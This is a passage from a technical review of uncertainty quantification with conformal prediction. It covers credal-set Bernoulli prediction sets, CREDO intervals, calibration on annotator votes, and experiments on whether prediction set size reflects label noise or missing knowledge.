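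Every distribution in the credal set is a mixture of the ones at its corners. The coverage under a mixture is the same mixture of the corners' coverages, so it is enough to check the corners. Finding the prediction sets is then a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. Javanmardi and colleagues call the resulting sets Bernoulli prediction sets, after the statistical term for a yes-or-no random draw.

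The second requirement follows from the first. Any b that works for the larger credal set also works for a smaller one inside it, so the minimum can't go up when the credal set shrinks. If the credal set is a single distribution, there is only one constraint, and the solution is the adaptive prediction set for that distribution.

### A worked example

The earlier credal set, in which A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1, is a triangle with corners (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). For 90% coverage, the answer is b = (1, 1, 0), the set {A, B}. No smaller set reaches 90% at every corner, because at the last one the two most probable labels, A and B, add up to exactly 0.9.

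A user with only the single estimate (0.65, 0.35, 0), which lies inside this triangle, would always include A and would include B with probability (0.9 − 0.65)/0.35, or about 71% of the time. Her set has only 1.71 labels on average, but its coverage depends on which member is true:

| True distribution | Coverage of {A, B} | Coverage with the single estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 100% | 91% |
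| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 100% | 89% |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 90% | 81% |

Including labels at random can make prediction sets smaller on average than any fixed rule can. For labels A, B and C and the credal set between (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the smallest fixed set with at least 80% coverage under every member has two labels. The linear programme always includes A and includes B and C with probability 1/3 each, which gives exactly 80% coverage at both endpoints with 1.67 labels on average. But two users with the same input and the same model may receive different sets.

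### What the size responds to

For the fair coin, the Bernoulli set at 90% coverage has 1.8 labels on average, because b₁/2 + b₂/2 must reach 0.9. For the untossed coin, whose credal set runs from 0 to 1, each side must be included with probability 0.9, which also gives 1.8. In general, complete noise and complete ignorance give sets of the same average size, because including every label with probability 0.9 gives 90% coverage under any distribution, and nothing smaller works if the credal set contains the uniform distribution.

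Ignorance does enlarge the set when the model leans towards one label. A coin known to land heads 90% of the time gets the single label "heads". If the probability of heads could instead be anywhere from 80% to 100%, the set has 1.5 labels on average. But a coin known to land heads exactly 80% of the time also gets 1.5 labels on average, so the size alone doesn't show which kind of uncertainty produced it.

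Javanmardi and colleagues illustrate the effect with an ensemble trained on three labels and one numerical input. One stretch of inputs had two equally probable labels, two others had only one label each, and the gaps between them had no data. Where there were data, the Bernoulli sets were similar to the adaptive sets computed from the ensemble's average. In the gaps, the Bernoulli sets grew, but the adaptive sets grew only in places. In a second example, shrinking a credal set reduced the expected size of the Bernoulli set from 2.49 to 2.28 labels. The adaptive set computed from the average grew from 2 to 2.23 labels because the average had moved.

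### Credal sets that contain the truth, always or mostly

A credal set is valid at an input if it contains the true label distribution there. If the credal sets are valid at every input, Bernoulli prediction sets have conditional coverage without calibration. No existing model supplies such credal sets, so Javanmardi and colleagues simulated them. They generated 1,000 inputs, each with ten random distributions over five labels, and took a random mixture of the ten as the true distribution. All 1,000 Bernoulli sets reached 90% coverage. Adaptive sets computed from the average of the ten distributions were smaller, but their coverage fell below 90% at a substantial fraction of inputs.

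A weaker condition is that the credal set is valid for at least a share 1 − ε of inputs. The prediction sets then reach the target coverage for at least that share too. Credal sets calibrated on annotators' votes meet this condition, and Javanmardi and colleagues used them with a total-variation score on CIFAR-10, taking the votes as the true distributions:

| Credal sets that contain the truth | Inputs with at least 90% coverage | Average coverage | Average number of labels |
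|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 100% | 6.55 |
| 80% | 93% | 99% | 1.72 |
| 70% | 84% | 95% | 1.18 |

More inputs get enough coverage than get a valid credal set, because a credal set can miss the true distribution and still produce a label set with enough coverage.

The jump from 1.72 to 6.55 labels comes from the radius of the credal sets. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 1. With a radius of 0.1 or less, {cat} has at least 90% coverage. With a radius of 0.2, up to 0.2 of the probability could belong to any one of the nine other labels, so each must be included half of the time to keep 90% coverage, and the set has 5.5 labels on average. All of that growth comes from missing knowledge, but the radius is the same for every photograph, so it reflects how far off the network is in general.

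On the other two datasets these sets were almost useless. For ChaosNLI, which has three labels, they averaged between 2.63 and 2.69 labels. For QualityMRI, 310 medical scans that several radiologists rated as good or bad, they averaged 1.80 of the two labels at all three settings. Including each label with probability 0.9, regardless of the input, would give average sizes of 2.7 and 1.8 and 90% coverage for every input.

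### Calibrating when nobody knows whether the credal set is valid

An ordinary ensemble comes with no promise of validity. Javanmardi and colleagues therefore replace 1 − α in the linear programme with an adjustable target λ, and choose λ by conformal risk control. This method, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others developed, extends conformal prediction from missed labels to other losses. The user picks a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as λ rises. She takes the smallest λ for which

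(sum of the losses on the n calibration examples + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ β.

If the data are exchangeable, the expected loss at a new input is then at most β.

The loss is 1 if the prediction set's coverage at an example is below 1 − α, and 0 otherwise. Computing it requires first-order data, because the coverage at an example is b·p. With this loss, the method reduces to ranking scores. An example's score is the lowest λ at which its coverage reaches 1 − α (90% here), and the threshold is the ⌈(1 − β)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score. Suppose the credal set is the triangle from the worked example, but the true distribution, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), lies outside it. At λ = 0.9, the set {A, B} has only 80% coverage. At λ = 0.95, C is included half the time and coverage reaches 90%, so the score is 0.95.

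With probability at least 1 − β over the calibration data and the new input, coverage at that input is at least 1 − α. Average coverage is therefore at least (1 − α)(1 − β), or 81% if α and β are both 10%.

The proof assumes that raising λ never lowers the coverage at an example, which isn't always true when the credal set misses the truth. For example, a credal set over four labels could have corners (0.75, 0.15, 0.10, 0) and (0.85, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075). When λ rises from 0.875 to 0.9, the prediction set grows from 1.875 to 2.25 labels on average, but the second label's probability of inclusion falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If the true distribution were (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), coverage would drop from 85% to 70%. An easy repair is to define the score as the lowest λ above which the example's coverage stays at or above 90%. The experiments reached their targets without this change.

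### Why the impossibility theorems still stand

The proof that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage in general relies on changing the label distribution in a region that the data almost never reach. Assuming that the credal sets are valid everywhere rules out that change, because a valid credal set limits what the label distribution can be in the region even when there are almost no data from it.

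Calibration requires no assumptions about the credal sets, but its guarantee is weaker. A share β of inputs may have poor coverage, and these inputs may all belong to one group, such as patients under 25. Ordinary conformal prediction can provide the same kind of guarantee without first-order data, but crudely, by requiring 99% coverage on average. With first-order data, the user can check coverage directly at each calibration example and doesn't have to require such high average coverage.

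### Results with ensembles

For the main experiment, Javanmardi and colleagues trained 20 networks per dataset, dropped the 40% whose outputs were farthest from the average, and used the mixtures of the remaining 12 as the credal set. They calibrated on 2,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, about 310 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and 31 scans from QualityMRI, and set both error rates to 10%. The last column gives the results when calibration treats each ordinary label as a distribution with all its probability on that label.

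| Dataset | Measure | No calibration | Calibrated on first-order data | Calibrated on ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | Inputs with at least 90% coverage | 52% | 90% | 52% |
| | Average number of labels | 1.09 | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| ChaosNLI (3 labels) | Inputs with at least 90% coverage | 61% | 91% | 90% |
| | Average number of labels | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| QualityMRI (2 labels) | Inputs with at least 90% coverage | 33% | 94% | 77% |
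| | Average number of labels | 1.36 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Without calibration, the ensembles' credal sets gave enough coverage at only a third to three fifths of inputs. First-order calibration fixed this on all three datasets. On the scans, however, the rule that ignores the input has 90% coverage at every scan with sets averaging 1.8 labels, and the calibrated sets were larger.

The credal set contributed little to these results. When Javanmardi and colleagues averaged the 12 networks into one distribution, computed adaptive sets from it and calibrated them in the same way, the share of inputs with enough coverage matched the credal-set result on every dataset. The sets were as small or slightly smaller, at 1.40, 2.39 and 1.93 labels. The credal set had a clearer effect without calibration, when Bernoulli sets reached 90% coverage for 33% of the scans and adaptive sets for 17%.

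They also tested photographs with added noise, after calibrating on clean ones. As the noise went from mild to severe, the uncalibrated Bernoulli sets grew from 1.63 to 2.11 labels and the adaptive sets from 1.26 to 1.45, but neither grew enough to maintain coverage. Even with first-order calibration, both kinds of set had 90% coverage for only 57% of the most damaged photographs, and the Bernoulli sets were slightly larger (3.57 labels against 3.30).

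### CREDO: a credal envelope for numbers

For numerical answers, Luben Cabezas, who had also led the work on EPICSCORE, and five others published *CREDO* in March 2026. It starts from a Bayesian model and goes through these steps at each input x:

1. Draw many plausible versions of the model, 1,000 in the experiments. Each version gives a low and a high quantile of the answer, usually the 5% and 95% quantiles.
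2. Discard the most extreme low quantiles and the most extreme high ones, a share γ(x)/2 of each. The lowest remaining low quantile and the highest remaining high quantile form the credal envelope, from ℓ(x) to u(x).
3. Calibrate the envelope as in conformalized quantile regression. With the threshold τ, the interval runs from ℓ(x) − τ to u(x) + τ.

The trimming share γ(x) depends on the distance from x to its k-th nearest training example. With the default settings, the method discards about 21% of the draws at each end for an input at the median distance, 14% at the 95th percentile of distances, and close to 5% for an input far from all the data. The envelope keeps more of the extreme versions of the model where there is less evidence. Average coverage holds for any choice of γ(x) that uses only the inputs.

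Take the terraced house and the castle again, with average quantiles of $200,000 and $260,000 for both, and normally distributed draws whose standard deviation is $2,000 for the house and $20,000 for the castle. If the terraced house is at the median distance, the castle is very far from the data and τ is $3,000, the widths break down as follows:

| Part of the interval's width | Terraced house | Castle |
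|---|---|---|
| Noise: average gap between the two quantiles | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Missing knowledge: envelope width minus that gap | $3,200 | $65,800 |
| Calibration: 2τ | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $69,200 | $131,800 |

This division is easier to interpret than the factors in CLEAR, but it is only as good as the Bayesian model. The part labelled missing knowledge contains only the disagreement among the model's draws, so a mistake that all the draws share ends up in one of the other two parts. Trimming keeps at most nearly all of the draws, so the envelope stays narrow far from the data if the draws agree there.

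The division worked as intended in simulations. In one, noise was equally low everywhere and only 1% of the data fell in a stretch in the middle, where the missing-knowledge part peaked. In another, only 2% of the data fell in the noisiest stretch, and the method still attributed a larger share of the width to missing knowledge there than elsewhere.

Tests on 12 real datasets compared CREDO with five other conformal methods over 30 random splits each. All the methods covered about 90% of the answers. CREDO with adaptive trimming had the best or tied-for-best interval score on nine datasets. On wave-energy data it scored 8.67, against 12.24 for EPICSCORE, the best of the other methods. On power-plant output it did worse, with 17.65 against 15.29. But CREDO ran on a neural network and the other methods on boosted trees, so these differences partly reflect which kind of model suits the data.

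The tests also looked at the 5% of test points that lay in the sparsest surroundings, comparing them with the 20% that lay in the most typical ones. This table sets the adaptive version of CREDO against conformalized quantile regression (CQR):

| Dataset | Width at unusual points relative to typical ones, CREDO | The same, CQR | Coverage at unusual points, CREDO | The same, CQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
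| Concrete strength | 1.15 | 0.83 | 92% | 87% |
| Education (STAR) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 87% | 79% |
| Wine quality (4,898 wines) | 1.25 | 0.88 | 90% | 82% |
| House prices | 1.64 | 1.36 | 92% | 89% |
| Superconductivity | 1.09 | 1.14 | 91% | 87% |
| Wave energy | 1.25 | 1.16 | 84% | 85% |

On the first three datasets, quantile regression gave unusual points narrower intervals than typical ones and covered too few of their answers, so CREDO added width where it was needed. The benefit was smaller or absent on the larger datasets. The share of the width attributed to missing knowledge was also higher at unusual points, markedly so on six of the 12 datasets, but this share can't be checked because the true division isn't known for real data.

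### When the credal set misses the truth

Both methods depend on the model's own set of plausible distributions. Calibration restores average coverage, or coverage at most inputs, but it can't put the true distribution into the set. Hofman and colleagues measured how often sets built from ensembles of ten networks include it, using annotators' vote shares as the truth. One construction used a trimmed ensemble, as in the Bernoulli experiments, and another came from *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025), which keeps models that explain the training data nearly as well as the best one. Width here is the gap between the highest and lowest probability the set gives a label, averaged over labels and inputs.

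| Dataset | Trimmed ensemble: contains the truth | Width | Relative likelihood: contains the truth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone (microscope images of mouse bone) | 3% | 0.12 | 4% | 0.16 |
| QualityMRI | 27% | 0.13 | 83% | 0.67 |
| Synthetic images of circles and ellipses | 23% | 0.12 | 5% | 0.09 |

The test is harsh because vote shares are noisy. The bone images have about 15 votes each, and if all 15 agree, the share is exactly 100%, which few networks output. But noise in the votes can't explain the whole failure. On the bone images, the average of the trimmed ensemble differed from the vote shares by 0.22 in total variation. Sampling 15 votes would alone produce a distance of about 0.15 if all three labels were equally probable, and less if one dominated. The only high rate in the table, 83%, comes from sets so wide that they exclude little.

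Other constructions also face this trade-off between containing the truth and staying small. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) presents a method that lets a user choose almost any point along the trade-off for CIFAR-10 and ChaosNLI, where earlier methods reached only one end. Choosing the point sensibly still requires first-order data. With ordinary labels, the user can check only the weaker property that some mixture of the ensemble's members is calibrated. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) explains that every valid credal set has this property, but so do many invalid ones.

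*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) sets the width of the credal set from the data near an input, without an ensemble. The method counts the training examples that resemble the new input in the network's internal representation, weighting closer ones more heavily. If the weighted count is e and the label shares among these examples are p̂, the credal set holds every distribution p whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from p̂, KL(p̂ ‖ p), is at most log(1/c)/e, where the user chooses c. If c = 0.1 and the nearby examples are split evenly between two labels, the first label's probability lies between 0.47 and 0.53 for a count of 1,000 and between 0.20 and 0.80 for a count of 10. With a count of zero, it can be anything from 0 to 1. These sets separate the two coins. Whether they contain the true distribution depends on the network placing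 unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones. If it represents an unknown animal as a typical cat, the count is high and the credal set is narrow around "cat".

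## 2025–2026: experiments on what set size measures

Prediction sets built from credal sets are designed to reflect missing knowledge. Most users, however, have only an ordinary classifier with ordinary conformal sets, and many take a large set as a sign that the input is ambiguous. In 2025, researchers began to test this interpretation against human annotators' judgments. In October 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues measured how much missing knowledge affects the sets when the conformal method refits the model.

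### Set size and entropy

A common measure of noise in labels is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the entropy of the label distribution at an input, averaged over all inputs. It is zero if every input determines its label. Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, proved that the sizes of conformal sets put an upper limit on it. With K labels and plenty of calibration data, their simplest limit is

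H(Y|X) ≤ h(α) + α · E[log(K − |C|), if the set misses] + (1 − α) · E[log |C|, if the set contains the label],

where |C| is the number of labels in the set and h(α) is the entropy of an event with probability α. Finding out whether the set contains the true label gives at most h(α) bits of information. If it does, the label is one of |C|, which leaves at most log |C| bits of uncertainty. If it doesn't, the label is one of the other K − |C|.

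With ten labels and 90% coverage, sets of one label limit the noise to 0.79 bits, the entropy when the top label has a probability of 0.9 and the other nine share the rest equally. Sets of two labels give a limit of 1.67 bits. A network that has learned nothing and gives every label the same probability needs sets of nine labels, which give a limit of 3.32 bits. That is the maximum entropy for ten labels, so the limit rules nothing out, and the labels may have no noise.

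Small sets therefore show that average noise is low, but large sets don't show that it is high. The limit applies to an average over inputs, so a photograph with a larger set isn't necessarily noisier than one with a smaller set. Correia and colleagues also used their limits as training objectives and obtained networks with smaller prediction sets.

Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, object that a limit in one direction can't establish that set size behaves like a measure of information. They define a penalty of 1 for each label in the set, plus 1/λ if the set misses the truth. Including a label with true probability p adds 1 to the penalty, and leaving it out adds p/λ on average. The set with the lowest average penalty therefore keeps every label with p ≥ λ, which is the rule with one probability threshold. That lowest average penalty at an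 input is the sum of min(1, p/λ) over its labels, and Zhang and Bates call the average of this sum over inputs the conformal entropy at λ.

The area under min(1, p/λ) as λ runs from 0 to 1 is p + p ln(1/p). Summed over the labels, these areas equal one plus the ordinary entropy in nats. Ordinary entropy therefore weights all thresholds equally, while the average set size at 90% coverage depends mostly on thresholds near the one that calibration picks. In a simulation, Zhang and Bates built two features that carried almost the same ordinary information about the label. One shrank the sets more at coverage levels above 60%, and the other did so at lower levels.

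Their main theorem bounds the drop in average set size when the user adds a feature, such as the fine detail of a photograph previously available only at low resolution. The drop lies between the drops in conformal entropy at the two calibrated thresholds, give or take one term for chance in the calibration data and one for the network's errors. If a network gives two labels a probability of 0.5 each when one of them is certain, then at λ = 0.3 its set contains both labels instead of one, and the extra label counts entirely as model error. Zhang and Bates warn that such errors can make a degraded copy of a feature look more informative than the original. The theorem justifies interpreting a drop in set size as a drop in noise when the network's probabilities are nearly right, but calibration doesn't establish that they are.

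### Set size and human labels

In *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Hagos and Lundström (2025) tested whether prediction sets reflect ambiguity in images. If the sets do, images that people labelled in more different ways should get larger sets. Hagos and Lundström trained eight kinds of network on each of four image collections, in which between five and fifty people had labelled each image. They computed sets with a single probability threshold, with adaptive prediction sets, and with a variant of the adaptive sets that penalises low-ranked labels.

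They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities rank the images in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Target coverage was 90% for ImageNet-ReaL, which has a thousand classes, and 95% for the other three. The table shows averages over the eight networks and also gives the correlation between set size and the entropy of the network's own output.

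| Collection | Images with two or more human labels | One threshold: human labels | One threshold: network's entropy | Adaptive sets: human labels | Adaptive sets: network's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs, 10 classes) | 56% | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| MLRSNet (satellite images, 46 classes) | 97% | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| FER+ (faces, 7 expressions) | 70% | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
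| ImageNet-ReaL (1,000 classes) | 16% | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.93 |

The third method gave nearly the same results as the ordinary adaptive sets. Across all 96 combinations of network, method and collection, the correlation with human labels was never above 0.41. Different people labeled one CIFAR-10H photograph as a bird, a cat, a dog and an airplane, but all three methods returned only "bird".

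The number of different labels ignores how many people chose each one, so Hagos and Lundström also compared set size with the entropy of the votes on the two datasets with full vote counts. On CIFAR-10H, the average correlation was 0.12 with one threshold and 0.24 with adaptive sets. On FER+, the averages were 0.43 and 0.29, respectively. They conclude that nobody should uncritically treat set size as a stand-in for noise.

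Some of the weakness comes from the test itself. On CIFAR-10H, the sets from the single threshold averaged 1.04 labels, so nearly all images had sets of the same size and set size could barely rank them. In the most extreme case, a network that was right on 94% of images produced sets averaging 1.006 labels, and the correlation was 0.02. A 99% target would have spread the sizes out more, as it did when Chau and colleagues used set size to detect unfamiliar images. Using their summaries of all the p-values instead of set size would also avoid the ties.

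The number of different human labels is also a crude measure of noise. One careless vote among fifty makes an image count as ambiguous, but if the label probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, a correct 95% set contains only one label. On the satellite images, the count measures how busy the scene is. People gave one picture the labels airplane, airport, buildings, cars, pavement and trees, all of which were presumably in it. Such a list gives little indication of how uncertain the answer is, which may explain why the correlations for this collection are close to zero.

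The results contain stronger evidence that set size depends on the network. Every network saw the same test images, with the same human labels, so the noise didn't differ between them. But the sets did:

| Collection | Network | Accuracy | Average size, one threshold | Average size, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLRSNet | DenseNet161 | 94.6% | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| MLRSNet | VGG-19 | 84.4% | 2.11 | 2.35 |
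| ImageNet-ReaL | DenseNet161 | 79.6% | 1.63 | 6.05 |
| ImageNet-ReaL | ResNet18 | 72.5% | 2.99 | 12.68 |

The weaker network's sets were about twice as large in most of these comparisons, and all of that difference is model error.

Results on language data were similar. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, used 29 models to compare several indicators of how difficult an example is. Their datasets included ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged each sentence pair. They averaged conformal set size over a pool of models, which should reduce the effect of any single model's peculiarities, but set size still rose only loosely with disagreement among the annotators. Indicators that use the correct answer, such as the share of models that get an example wrong, usually matched human disagreement better than those that don't, including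 set size.

Unlike these tests, *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* calibrated on the annotators' votes. Eight astronomers sorted 1,256 images into two standard shapes and a hybrid of the two, and the researchers drew 100 labels per galaxy from the votes for calibration, as Stutz and colleagues had proposed. Set size and conformal confidence both correlated only weakly with the entropy of a separate Bayesian network's predictions. The comparison involves two different networks, so it can't show which was nearer the truth. The votes were also flawed, because several astronomers said they chose the second standard shape by default when an image was too blurred to tell. This shared habit makes the votes agree on ambiguous images.

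### Where the ambiguity gets lost

Split conformal sets depend on an image only through the network's output, so they don't reflect any ambiguity that the output leaves out.

Networks leave out disagreement among labelers partly because they are usually trained on a single label per example, often the majority's. The better a network learns these labels, the less its output shows of the disagreement behind them. In the radio galaxy study, calibrating on the votes loosened the threshold, but the network's ranking of the galaxies still reflected the majority labels it had learned from.

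Hagos and Lundström checked that their networks were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The median gap between confidence and accuracy was only 2.4 percentage points. But a network can be well calibrated and still miss all the ambiguity. Suppose half of the images have one certain label and the other half are equally likely to have either of two labels. A network that gives its first choice a probability of 0.75 on every image is right 75% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its prediction sets are unrelated to ambiguity.

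Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, show that model error also gets counted as noise in networks that predict a number together with the variance of the noise. Such a network learns the variance from its own prediction errors, so those errors inflate the noise estimate. The paper uses a simulated curve like that of Rossellini and colleagues, which is hard to learn at low inputs, where there is little noise. An ensemble failed to learn the difficult part because its training penalised complicated solutions. It estimated high noise there and low epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the truth. At an input of 0.1, the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so if the prediction is off by 0.5, the estimated standard deviation is about fifty times too large.

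Zargarbashi and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure noise at an input until the missing knowledge there is small. The same limit applies to set size, because when a weak network returns five labels, the user can't tell how many of them a perfect network would keep. The weak correlations in the image tests therefore show only that set size often doesn't follow noise for the networks people train. Zhang and Bates's theorem implies that it would for a network close to the truth, and the tests don't rule that out.

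*Can we trust our models?* (2026) disputes part of the argument by Jiménez and colleagues. It agrees that the spread of a second-order predictor can't capture a systematic error, but claims that the predictor can still be trustworthy locally if it meets a condition called epistemic calibration. In a conformal set, the systematic error then shows up in the threshold instead.

### What refitting does to a set

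Full conformal prediction refits the model for every candidate label, so its sets depend on more than one fixed output. Formability, Φ, is the rise in the candidate's probability after the refit. The earlier formula for it is a special case of a rule for how any added example changes a Bayesian's beliefs.

Let p be the probability that a plausible model gives the candidate label at the new input, and let w be the average of p over the plausible models before the refit. Adding the input with this label multiplies each model's weight by p/w. The average of any quantity h that varies between the models then changes from E[h] to

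E[hp]/w = E[h] + Cov(h, p)/w.

For h = p, this gives Φ = Var(p)/w, as before.

The same rule describes how the refit changes the calibration scores. Let h be the probability that a model assigns to the true label of a calibration example. The refit raises this probability if models that assign more probability to the candidate label also tend to assign more to that example's true label. For calibration examples unrelated to the new input, the covariance is close to zero, so their scores barely change.

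Zargarbashi and colleagues use this to take the difference between split and full sets apart. They define a label's margin as its probability minus the threshold, so that the set contains the label if the margin is zero or more. Then

full margin = split margin + A + Φ − T.

A is the change from adding the calibration data, but not the new input, to the training data. When the new input is then added too, Φ is the rise in the candidate's probability and T is the rise in the threshold.

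The network gives a photographed animal a 0.20 probability of being a fox, and the threshold is 0.30. Suppose that training on the calibration data raises the threshold to 0.35, because a better model gives true labels higher probabilities. The fox's probability also falls to 0.15 if the calibration data contain many similar animals, but it stays at 0.20 if they contain none.

| | Familiar animal | Unfamiliar animal |
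|---|---|---|
| Split margin | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| A, from the better fit | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Φ, the rise in the fox's probability | +0.02 | +0.25 |
| −T, from the threshold | −0.01 | 0 |
| Full margin | −0.19 | +0.10 |

The full set includes "fox" only for the unfamiliar animal, mostly because of Φ.

In a simulation with three classes and 42 calibration points, refitting raised every candidate label's probability by 0.3 to 0.4 at a point with no calibration data nearby, but raised the wrong labels' probabilities by at most 0.13 at a point inside a cluster. Zargarbashi and colleagues also checked the formulas on a small regression problem where they could compute all the averages exactly. At a point with few neighbours, Φ reached 0.24 while the threshold moved by at most 0.03. At a point with many neighbours, Φ never exceeded 0.02.

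### The experiments on photographs and papers

In tests by Zargarbashi and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CoraML, a graph of scientific papers, full conformal sets became smaller than split ones only with more calibration data or fewer input features. Practitioners often expect full conformal sets to be smaller because the model is trained on all the labelled data.

To isolate the benefit of the better fit, they trained one model on the training and calibration data together and then scored the calibration data with it. This gives small sets but breaks the coverage guarantee, because the model has already seen the calibration labels and fits them better than it would fit new examples. With a target of 90%, coverage was about 57% on CoraML with 50 calibration points and about 49% on CIFAR-10 with 100. It approached 90% as the calibration data grew. Part of the extra size of full conformal sets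 is therefore needed for valid coverage when the model still changes easily with its training data.

Refitting takes a lot of computation, so it is useful to know in advance whether full conformal sets would be smaller. Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate their size by leaving out 50 calibration points one at a time and refitting as if each were the new input. The estimates were close to the actual sizes on both datasets.

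The crossover depends on the score. With adaptive prediction sets, split conformal prediction gave smaller sets for every amount of training and calibration data on both datasets, though the gap shrank as the data grew. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest that with this score the gap reflects how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones in general, but they leave the exact relation open.

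### Why the difference in size is a poor measure

Zargarbashi and colleagues tried measuring missing knowledge by the difference in size between the full conformal set, which responds to it, and the split conformal set, which doesn't. This measure did badly on images, graphs and language questions.

The difference counts only labels whose margin crosses zero. In the example of the unfamiliar animal, the margin for "fox" before the last step is −0.15. With Φ = 0.14, "fox" is left out of the set and the difference is zero. With Φ = 0.16, it is included and the difference is one label, although the amount of missing knowledge is almost the same. The difference can also be zero because the better fit removes one label while formability adds another.

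The variance w·Φ, added up over the labels, keeps the information that the count throws away. In their simulation with three clusters of points, one per label, Zargarbashi and colleagues knew the true noise and compared the variance with the entropy of the network's output. Noise and entropy both run from 0 to 1:

| Position of the new point | True noise | Entropy of the output | Variance from formability |
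|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between three distant clusters | about 1 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.28 |
| The same place, after the clusters have merged there | 1 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Centre of one cluster | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Far beyond that cluster, with no data nearby | 0 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

The entropy is high in three of the four rows. Only the variance distinguishes the merged clusters, which have random labels and plenty of data, from the two places with little data. The last row has no noise, and a set based on the network's output alone would be large there only because the network has little training data in that place.

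### How well formability works in practice

Real datasets don't show how much uncertainty comes from noise and how much from missing knowledge, so Zargarbashi and colleagues mostly tested how well each measure identifies the images that a network gets wrong. On images and graphs, formability performed close to the best established methods with 50 to a few thousand labelled examples.

Wrong answers can come from noise as well as from ignorance, so this is a weak test for a measure of ignorance alone. To control partly for noise, Zargarbashi and colleagues sorted 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs into four groups by how much people had disagreed on each one, with about 51 people per photograph. Every method got worse at picking out errors as disagreement rose, and formability stayed near the best in each group, so its success doesn't come only from avoiding pictures that people find ambiguous. But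 other measures did about as well, including the plain entropy of the network's output, which can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Formability did less well on some unfamiliar data, such as photographs with added random noise, where an older measure that also refits for every label, the regret of Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019), was often better. Regret is the logarithm of one plus the sum of the Φ values, without multiplying each by w. Suppose a network gives an unknown animal a probability close to 1 of being a cat and 0.005 of being a fox, but a single labelled example would raise the fox probability to 0.405. The fox label then adds 0.4 to the sum used in regret, but only 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002 to the variance. When a network is confident, its missing knowledge therefore tends to show up less in the variance than in regret, which may be why regret does better on unfamiliar inputs.

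Both measures require a refit for every label at every new input. Zargarbashi and colleagues limited the computation by using large, already trained image networks and refitting only a small final part. The variance formula is only approximate for such networks. The standard approximation considers only models close to the trained one, while refitting has the advantage that it can find a quite different model that explains the data almost as well.

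For language models, even this took too much computation, so Zargarbashi and colleagues replaced each refit with a single approximate update to a small add-on to the model. They tested only multiple-choice questions with four answers. The entropy of the four answer probabilities identified errors better than formability did. The researchers suspect that the approximation was too rough, and they leave open how to define formability for a model that writes free text.

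Formability measures how much the plausible models differ, so it has the same limitation that Jiménez and colleagues point out in ensembles. If the user fits a straight line to plenty of data from a curve, one more example barely moves the line, so Φ is close to zero even where the line is far from the curve.
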